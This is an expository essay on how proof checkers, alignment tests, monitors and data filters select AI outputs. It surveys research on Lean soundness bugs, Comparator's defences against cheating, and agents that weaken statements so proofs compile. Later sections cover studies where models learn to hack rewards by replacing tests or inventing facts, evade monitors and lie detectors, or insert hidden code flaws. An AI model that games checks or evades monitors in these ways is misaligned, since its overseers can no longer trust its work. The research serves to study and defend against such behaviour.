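A proof checker is the strongest selector now in use because it examines every step of an argument that covers all cases. Unit tests try a limited number of inputs and numerical evaluators approximate, so both can accept something false. Proof checkers work on formal proofs, which people or programs write in a language exact enough for a computer to check each step mechanically. Most AI systems for mathematics use the language Lean.

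In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, explain that just as a number ρ has the type "real number", a proof of ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1". Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the claimed type, which is mechanical. One of their examples is a proof that if ρ < 1, then 1 − ρ is positive. The first step applies a library theorem, that a − b is positive exactly when b < a, to turn the goal into ρ < 1. The second step uses the assumption ρ < 1 to prove that goal.

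Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, only checks proofs. Authors usually write tactics, commands that build the proof expression for them. The kernel then checks the result, so bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, according to the Lean Language Reference. This design meets the de Bruijn criterion, which allows a program that finds proofs to be arbitrarily large and unreliable as long as a small, separate program can check its output. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats even Lean's own proof-building code and mathematical library, which run to millions of lines, as untrusted.

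A faultless kernel has a false acceptance rate of zero for the exact statement it checks. The ratio in the odds rule is then infinite, and the proposer's skill, honesty and number of attempts affect how long it takes to get a proof but not whether an accepted proof is right. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner et al., 2025) relied on this to combine work from many volunteers and automated provers. It settled all 22,028,942 possible implications among 4,694 algebraic laws, far too many for human moderators to review.

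### Compiling is not verifying

A Lean file is a program. Besides stating theorems, it can add axioms, define new commands, or use the placeholder "sorry" in place of any missing proof. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) warn that a file can therefore compile without proving what it should.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that some proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean, compiled and did not contain the word "sorry" but still depended on that placeholder. An audit of the axioms behind the proofs revealed the dependence. On a set of competition problems, the audit removed 4 proofs with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128 attempts. With a tree search instead of independent attempts, it removed 11 and 19. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug that allowed proofs of this kind.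 In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one tactic could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel. The error was in the software around the kernel, which counted successes that the kernel had never checked.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. As a precaution, it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones, without claiming that the models intend to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called Comparator.

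### FrontierMath Erdős

Comparator determines the results of *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark that gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, without human help, for at most $300 and within 72 hours.

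Comparator checks an untrusted submission against a trusted copy of the conjecture. It accepts the submission only if the proof is of the identical statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes when Comparator replays all of it through the kernel. The model and Comparator work in separate, isolated containers with no network access.

| Kind of cheating | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Altering Lean or its library in the model's own container | Only the text of the submission leaves that container |
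| Running code during compilation to change the verdict | Compilation takes place in a sandbox, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it |
| Proving a similar but easier statement | The statement must match the trusted copy |
| Changing a definition that the statement uses | Every definition behind the statement must match too |
| Assuming the result | Only Lean's three standard axioms are allowed |
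| Avoiding the kernel's checks | Comparator runs them all again from the start |

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more. For one of those three, Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest of n positive whole numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if every subset of them has a different sum. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no.

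The failures also show the selector's value. Adamczewski and Bloom ran 172 complete attempts on 56 of the conjectures that stayed open, and Comparator accepted nothing. If each attempt had ended in a single wrong submission, a checker that accepted 1% of wrong submissions would have had an 82% chance of accepting at least one. With Comparator, long searches on hard problems cost only money, which came to more than $220,000 over all the attempts.

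A model sometimes finds a correct argument but fails to write it in Lean, often because the library lacks standard results the argument relies on. These failures are false rejections in a sense, so the benchmark may understate what the models can do.

Stricter checking also takes longer. On 1,000 real requests, Xin and colleagues found that Comparator's median time was 99 times that of their own checker, which rejects placeholders, extra axioms and altered statements but does not replay every proof through the kernel. They accept that some rare, adversarial submissions could get past their checker. Speed matters most in training, where a single step may require thousands of checks. But a gap in the checker also does more damage there than in a one-off test, because a model rewarded for invalid proofs will learn to produce more of them.

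### Faults in the trusted parts

Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several faults in the kernel and the software beneath it.

Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect anyone who used Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). A more serious fault came to light on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in the kernel. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers say they released a fix within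 an hour of Gopinathan's report, in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

This bug worked even through Comparator. A second, independent kernel called nanoda did not have it, and Comparator can run both kernels. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a user who does this need only assume that one or the other is correct. Running both would stop almost any accidental error, but an adversary who knows a bug in each can still get a false proof past them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a proof can exploit unrelated bugs in both kernels at once, as Kumar demonstrated.

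In September, the developers fixed three more faults that could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models and reported them. One also affected nanoda, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), but the developers believe that a third checker, Lean4Lean, did not share it. The same release added defensive checks to the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found a weakness in Lean's handling of text that made a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked. The company stresses in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that this was not a flaw in the kernel's logic. The developers have patched it too.

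The three faults Selsam reported all require a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter when the author is honest. An adversarial proposer needs only one working exploit, and the models that can now find proofs can also find exploits. However, once the kernel is repaired, anyone can rerun old proofs through it and withdraw those that fail. A test suite's past verdicts are much harder to revisit when nobody knows which test was missing.

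Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a checker in Lean, partly with the aim of proving the kernel itself correct, and verified parts of it. The checker could check all of Lean's mathematical library and took 20–50% longer than the official kernel. But a proof about a kernel needs its own checker and logic, so some doubt remains. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to handle this doubt: use an independent checker, prove the kernel correct in a further theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect. Each leaves fewer things to trust, but none removes the need for trust entirely.

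### What the reader still has to check

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every sign is positive. There are fast ways to compute the determinant. VP ≠ VNP means that circuits that compute the permanent using additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

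Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI's version runs to 440,000 lines. Readers can rely on the result without trusting either model or reading all those lines, but a person has to check that the Lean file adds no extra assumptions and uses the usual definitions of VP and VNP. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one described in the paper, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

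Experts already rely on such proofs before they understand them. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and OpenAI's AI has since proved the stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read in place of 249 pages. Reading those statements is the one job that Lean leaves to people, but OpenAI's files listed them as "agent-reviewed", which means that AI agents had done the job so far.

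Twelve statements are quick to read but not necessarily easy to judge, because each rests on definitions and conventions. Mejari and colleagues point out that Lean defines division by zero as zero. A formula for estimating a quantity from data can therefore have a value in Lean even when the data contain no information about that quantity, and a reader who expects the formula to be undefined in that case will misread the theorem.

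Ordinary mathematical words can be ambiguous too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. These nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, the answer depended on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set as N grows. For the numbers that begin with the digit 1, this share keeps moving between about 1/9 (the lower density) and 5/9 (the upper density), so the set has no exact density. The agent disproved the claim about exact density and proved the claim about upper density, while the claim about lower density remains open. The kernel correctly accepted both proofs, but it could not determine which question Erdős had asked.

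A public library supplied 50 of the 68 formal statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Where the library offered several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom checked that each one faithfully expressed the original problem. The benchmark also avoids questions that leave part of the answer blank. Comparator can process these, but a submission may fill the blank with the question itself and then prove that the question is equivalent to itself, which is a valid proof but doesn't answer the question. According to Reservoir, a further checker, possibly human, should always review such answers.

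AI agents can also change the statements they are meant to prove. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents write 126,367 lines of Lean to formalise a long proof in quantum computing. When a step was hard, agents sometimes added an assumption or weakened a conclusion, which the researchers call statement drift. In one case, an agent was supposed to prove that two expressions were equal, but it defined the first as the second, so the proof compiled at once. On 29 April, only one explicit placeholder remained in the project, but 114 of its 283 target statements were not fully formalised. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of placeholders to ten, and the agents later filled them all. One of the mathematicians behind the original proof then audited the main theorems.

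Selection favored these weakened statements, even if no agent meant to deceive, because agents kept what compiled and a weaker statement is easier to prove. Comparator blocks such changes to a theorem when it has a trusted copy of the statement, but a long project contains hundreds of intermediate statements that agents write themselves. When an agent writes both a statement and its proof, it writes part of the test that the proof must pass.

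Formalisation can also correct the human version. Lu and colleagues found missing conditions and wrong error bounds in the published proof. The wording of a well-known textbook lemma suggests that it holds in every possible case, but Mejari and colleagues found that it holds only with probability 1.

### From theorems to software

A program can also come with a proof. The statement being proved is then a specification, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". A single bad run refutes that claim. A proof can establish it for every input, which no number of successful runs can do.

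This already works for narrow properties. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for programs that users load into the core of an operating system. Each program comes with a certificate of its safety. The researchers proved the checker sound, then ran it and an existing checker on about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same test exposed at least five bugs in the existing checker.

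Cost has kept such proofs rare, and AI may change that. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents through consumer subscriptions, produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design in five weeks. Earlier projects of this kind took expert teams years. No person reviewed any of the proofs, and Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. In the first version sent for manufacture, however, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from descriptions checked in Lean. AI agents had written the design for the rest directly. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, warns that the experience may not carry over to other people.

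If proofs become this easy to produce, a company could refuse to run any AI-written program without one, and would no longer need to know whether the model was honest. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI would go further and require a proof that an AI system's actions stay within set limits on harm. Such a proof needs a definition of harm and a mathematical model of the world the system acts in.

Defining what to prove is the harder part. A specification that covered only a program's outputs would accept the insecure password check from the SusVibes tests, which leaked information through its response time. The proof would be correct but would not rule out the leak. Nobody has a formal definition for many of the harms that matter, such as a sales pitch that misleads without saying anything false.

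An incomplete specification has the same weakness as any selector that always accepts a particular kind of harmful candidate. An adversarial model can write harmful programs of just that kind, and selection then gives no protection, no matter how reliable the checker is.

A proof also covers a mathematical description of a program, but the program has to run on real software and hardware. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), an article posted on Hacker News by bumbledraven, describes two faults that a program's proofs did not cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct. Both faults lay outside the verified code, which is some evidence in favour of verification, but an attacker needs only one fault anywhere in the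 system.

Hickey proposes moving human effort from proofs to specifications. People write down what they want before any code exists, and AI agents then search the description for gaps and contradictions. Once the agents have proved a result, they restate it in simpler terms and prove that the simpler version follows from the full one. If the restatement is clear, a reader may underestimate what the proof guarantees but will not overestimate it. This helps with specifications that are hard to read, but less with harms that nobody thought to mention. If the same model helps write both the specification and the program, one misunderstanding can also affect both, as happened when models wrote their own tests, and the proof would still pass.

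## Rejecting models that fail an alignment test, or training against the test

A proof checker can only check an exact statement, and nobody has one for whether an AI model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. Developers therefore have to use tests that are sometimes wrong. Here the candidates are whole models, the proposer is the training process, and the selector is an alignment test. A developer can keep the test out of training, discard any model that fails it, and train another. Or the developer can train the model to pass the test, for example by penalising it whenever it fails.

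*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an overview of the debate about this choice, summarises an example that Matt MacDermott published in 2025. In the example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models trained using randomly picked ideas, it would on average pass 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who discards failures until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

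Training the model to pass may leave the chance at 10%. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails has a near-identical version that is just as misaligned but passes. Training changes a model in small steps, so it would probably turn the failing version into the passing one. All models would then pass, so the test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones.

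The 50% follows from the odds rule, because starting odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by a ratio of 9 give even odds. The 10% is a judgement, as MacDermott acknowledges, because it depends on what the penalty does to models that fail. On average, 81 of the 100 models are misaligned and fail. If the penalty made about half of those models aligned and merely taught the rest to pass, training against the test would also give a 50% chance.

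MacDermott compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test for this by asking for the translation of a single phrase. One asks strangers in the street, and the first to translate it correctly probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, so the first person to read it can look up the translation.

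### What discarding models requires

Discarding models that fail an alignment test helps little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this, but notes that several decent tests can together be as good as one excellent test if their errors are independent. Passing seven tests this weak would raise the chance to about 56%. Passing three tests that are each right 90% of the time would raise it to 88%, but the developer would have to train about 120 models, on average, to find one that passed all three.

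Cost matters even in the original example, where only 18% of models pass. A developer who can afford three training runs has a 55% chance of finding no model that passes, and would then have to use a model that failed or use none.

Training ideas may also fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But a developer who keeps trying ideas will eventually get a pass in either case, so the model that passes is aligned only 10% of the time. Each failure is evidence that alignment is hard, so a model that passes after one failure has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one that passes after two has about a 1% chance.

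MacDermott replies that testing helps when some ideas work and others don't, and doubts that every idea would work even if alignment is easy. In a milder version of the problem, either a fifth of ideas work or none do, with equal probability. Discarding failures until a model passes then gives a 35% chance of alignment, which is lower than 50% but much higher than the 10% chance without testing.

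The example also assumes that the developer picks ideas at random. In practice, developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, which makes the process partly adaptive, like an evolutionary search. MacDermott accepts this too, but argues that the process is still much closer to random sampling than to training directly on the test. Machine-learning researchers routinely choose between models by their results on held-out data. They can end up with a model that suits only that data, but this is a much smaller problem than with training data.

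### When training on the test could be better

A published response to MacDermott argues that neither method is always better. The odds rule applies to both, but training can change the starting odds as well as the test's ratio, P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned). Training on the test is better if it multiplies the starting odds by more than it divides the ratio. If every model in MacDermott's example learns to pass, the ratio falls from 9 to 1. Training is then better only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, a share above 25% is enough.

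The response gives a reason the starting odds might rise that much. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so rewarding it for passing the test could give it better aims. If those aims persist as the model becomes more capable, training against the test has worked, even if the test can no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. Keeping the test out of training might not have preserved its value anyway, since a capable misaligned model may be able to pass a test it has never trained on.

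Training on a poor test can also lower the starting odds. For example, a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes is easier to pass for a thoroughly dishonest model than for an honest one with small flaws. The response recommends using good tests to learn which training ideas to drop, and this should work better than repeatedly drawing from the same list.

Nobody has measured these quantities for whole models, because nobody can yet say with confidence which models are aligned. Experiments have instead studied narrower faults, such as wrong answers, lies and reward hacking, where researchers know the truth and can track how a selector's errors change during training.

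### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a selector's error random if it depends on nothing about the question or the answer except whether the answer is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors are the only ones a model can learn to trigger, which it can do by producing answers with that property.

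Suppose a selector gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts. Let t be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the errors are random, correct answers earn t on average and wrong ones earn f, so the advantage of being correct is

**t − f**

Training still favours correct answers as long as the selector accepts them at a higher rate (t) than wrong answers (f), but the advantage is smaller. With t at 90% and f at 30%, it is 60% of what a perfect selector would give. But if the selector always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind gets an average reward of 1, while correct answers get 0.9. Training then favours that error, even if the selector accepts only 30% of wrong answers overall.

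*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that systematic errors can slow learning, stop it early or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. An overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme case. The researchers trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the checker would accept, and answers it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

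The checker gave correct answers and the errors it accepted the same reward. Moya and colleagues prove that the share of errors among accepted answers grows whenever a training step raises the probability of accepted errors by a larger factor than that of correct answers. Part of the pressure towards accepted errors comes from those already present, which contribute to the reward in proportion to their share and so tend to reinforce themselves more as they become more common.

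Whether a flawed selector helps can therefore depend on the starting mixture. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell; when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues prove that the checker's record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because the checker gives the same verdicts either way. Detecting the problem therefore requires outside information. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% of test answers were correct. When they audited only a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. These audits always gave the right verdict, though, and no error-free audit exists for alignment.

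### Training against monitors for reward hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens when the selector's errors are realistic. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks, each with a loophole the model could exploit.

| Task | What the reward was for | Reward hack |
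|---|---|---|
| Programming | Passing the tests | Replacing the tests |
| Medical advice | Agreeing with a physician, with half credit for agreeing with the patient instead | Endorsing a patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biographies | Accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counted double | Inventing facts |

The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack the programming task in all ten runs.

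The researchers then added monitors that penalised suspected hacks. One was a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, and another was a much larger language model acting as a judge. The probe was right on 76% of programming answers collected beforehand and the judge on 86%, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly replacing some correct verdicts with wrong ones. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at teaching the model to solve the problems.

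The expected rewards help to explain why. A working program earned 3.5 points, and so did a successful hack. The penalty was 3 points. At the time hacking usually took off, the model could solve about 35% of the problems. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. More generally, when the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution and the monitor errs at random, equally often on hacks and honest attempts, honesty pays better if

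**monitor's accuracy > 1 − (share of problems solved) / 2**

At a 35% success rate, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. A random monitor that is right 70% of the time falls short of that threshold, but the model can't make hacking more profitable by looking for hacks the monitor misses. It can do so when the monitor is realistic. If the model finds a kind of hack that the monitor catches only 20% of the time, those hacks earn 2.9 points on average, however well the monitor detects other kinds.

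A monitor's accuracy before training is measured on hacks that the model may later stop using. In the biography task, a probe that caught 68% of hacks in data prepared beforehand caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training. In the programming task, two judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, were both right about 85% of the time before training. Yet models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally held up better, although Wong and colleagues tested only four.

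A monitor can also get worse without any visible hacking. In one run, a very sensitive probe wrongly flagged about 60% of answers at the start. By the end it flagged almost none, and the model had never learned to hack, so the training looked like a success. But on a saved collection of hacks, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of any hacking that started later.

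### Dropping hacks, and making honesty easier

A pipeline can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, which gives the model less information about what the monitor detects. To test how well this could work, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every confirmed hack. Reward hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs.

They trace this to their definition of a hack, which covered only answers that replaced the tests without solving the problem. Answers that replaced the tests and solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. Because nothing penalized replacing the tests, the habit could spread. The selector applied this definition correctly, but it judged each answer separately and let through a habit that led to hacking, much as filtered training data can pass on traits that the filter was meant to remove.

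Small or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking in the programming task. Larger ones suppressed it better, but also trained the model more strongly to satisfy the monitor. With the heaviest penalty in one design, the model ended up giving only wrong answers that the monitor didn't flag in 40% of runs.

Easier training problems reduced reward hacking even without a monitor. Six of ten runs ended in reward hacking when the model could initially solve 49% of the programming problems, compared with all ten when it could solve only 20%. Training twice as long on the easier problems made little difference, so they had not merely delayed the hacking. This fits the formula above, since a model that solves more problems gains more from honest attempts. A random monitor would need to be right more than 90% of the time on the harder problems, but only about 76% on the easier ones.

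In the same runs, discarding whole models could work only where training produced some good ones. On the easier problems, four of ten unmonitored models didn't learn to hack. If a test was as accurate as MacDermott's and wasn't used in training, selecting with it would raise the chance of getting such a model from 40% to 86%. Selection couldn't have helped on the harder problems, where no model was good.

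For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or dropped the answers that a probe flagged. Together, these changes cut reward hacking in the medical task by 22–23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, they cut it by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe.

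Training against a monitor can therefore work, but the study used one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers knew every loophole in advance. A developer worried about misalignment may not know what the monitor should look for, and a more capable model may find errors that the small one could not.

### Which tests to keep out of training

Experiments with lie detectors also support both sides. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models in a setting where undetected lies earned more reward than honest answers. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and the model was free to move far from its starting point, about 90% of its answers were undetected lies. A strong penalty on divergence from the starting model, which was mostly honest, brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered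 much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found the same pattern across a wider range of model sizes and two model families, although lying changed more gradually with the detector's sensitivity. These results support the response's claim that training on a test can be worthwhile, at least when the test is sensitive or the model starts out honest and changes little during training. They also show that a lot can go wrong even when the detector catches most lies.

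Using several different monitors may make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to insert hidden flaws into code. When the researchers trained it against a monitor of its code alone or its written reasoning alone, it used that reasoning to evade the monitor. When they trained it against both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it insert flaws undetected.

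The overview favours using some tests in training and reserving others for evaluation. Once a model has trained on a test, passing it is only weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model would probably pass too. A reserved test can still catch such a model if it doesn't share the training test's errors. Using a different judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never encountered fell by 30–34%.

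Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on that study, suggests training against a fixed probe, then building a new one to check the result. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe while the model learns. They may suppress bad behaviour more effectively, but they could also teach the model to represent information in ways that no probe can easily read, including the one held back for the final check.

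## Filtering model-written training data

Developers can also remove bad behaviour from training data before a model learns from it. One model, the teacher, writes examples, a filter discards the bad ones, and another model, the student, trains on the rest. The teacher is the proposer and the filter is the selector. Model-written examples are much cheaper than human-written ones, and they can pass a strong model's skills on to a smaller one, which is called distillation. But the filter checks one example at a time, and any harm appears in the student, which learns from thousands of examples together.

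### How many errors a filter can miss

Models trained on unfiltered model-written data often perform worse than the model that wrote it, a problem called model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a filter that makes many mistakes can prevent this.

In their mathematical model, the teacher sorts items into two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. The filter keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. A simple classifier then learns from an unlimited number of the labels that remain. Feng and colleagues prove that it becomes perfectly accurate if

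**p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)**

If p is above this threshold, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth.

The odds rule explains the threshold because the condition is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. If a filter keeps 95% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, the threshold is a teacher error rate of about 90%, so the student could become perfect even if its teacher were wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

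Real training showed a similar but less abrupt pattern. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, then trained new models on its answers. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers was worse than the original. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy, and the new model still beat the original when the filter kept every correct answer and up to about half of the wrong ones. The original model could not have done this filtering itself. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60% of matrices, but the one it rated most likely was correct for only 19%.

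A more capable model can be a worse filter. In another experiment, Llama-2 learned to summarise news from an eighth of a large collection of articles, then wrote summaries for the whole collection. Feng and colleagues trained new copies of Llama-2 on different selections of these summaries. Selecting the summaries most predictable to Llama-2 produced a better model than the one that wrote them. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random. They suggest that Llama-3's scores were less informative about text written by a different model, and that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn. The values of φ and ψ, measured on the summaries before training, predicted the results better than the selecting model's skill did.

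The best selection method picked the Llama-2 summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Training on the top eighth beat training on all the human-written summaries. But word overlap is a measure of quality, and these experiments did not test whether a student model had picked up anything harmful.

The formula covers errors that correct labels can outweigh, but it offers little reassurance about a rare habit that later training rewards. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most standard models were not initially inclined to exploit a faulty reward, and reinforcement learning could improve them despite the fault. After the models trained on about 15,600 examples written by another model, of which fewer than 200 (1.2%) showed reward hacking, they hacked far more during reinforcement learning. In sets of 2,000 examples, having 5% show reward hacking was enough to start the habit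 in most models.

### Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged cheating

A stricter filter would have helped in those cases, because the harm was visible in individual examples. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a perfect filter would be enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, one test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

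The researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining prompts and answers.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, training on honest answers reduced hacking, as expected.

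The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on hacks alone. One reader of the post objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction, which gave the model a reason to hack only when told to. Training on hacks with the instruction also deleted is the fairer comparison, and it produced the largest increase.

If a model works better with a long set of instructions, a developer can collect its answers and train it to produce them without the instructions. This is a known way to make prompted behaviour permanent. Here, surprisingly, some of the prompted behaviour survived a filter designed to remove it.

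The written reasoning in the examples may explain this. A language model classified half of the reasoning traces as mentioning the tests, 32% as stating an intention to pass them, and 20% as recognising that one was wrong. The trace for the smallest-number problem discusses adding a condition to work around the faulty test, but the final program is correct. The filter checked only the program, so the student also learned to think about special-casing. Most examples were less suggestive. In a random sample of ten traces that a reader requested, the researchers judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

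Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before training. All of them still hacked more than they did after training with the instruction left in. Because the effect appears in several models, it probably comes at least partly from the content of the reasoning. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this directly, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

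Another reader suggested that the filter might have missed some hacks, since it relied on a language model's judgement. The researchers replied that they had checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the model had missed. In such a small set, those would have made up 1–2% of the examples, about the share that mattered in *Countdown-Code*. The drop in hacking with the instruction left in does not rule out further misses, because the model may learn more from a hack when nothing in the prompt explains it. A multiple-choice version of the experiment is better evidence. The model reasoned about a problem and then picked either an honest program or a special-cased one, so the researchers could identify every hack without a judge, and the effect still appeared.

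The labels were perfect only with respect to hacking. One of the ten randomly chosen programs has an ordinary bug. It should calculate how many swaps will sort a list of 0s and 1s, but it counts the 0s on the wrong side of each 1.

The study covers one kind of programming task, and the researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models reward hack. But it shows a risk in generating data under one prompt and training under another. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the same mechanism in reverse. The model writes answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under prompts that permit it. This reduced several kinds of gaming, including special-casing and flattery, without improving how answers were scored in training.

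### Traits in unrelated data

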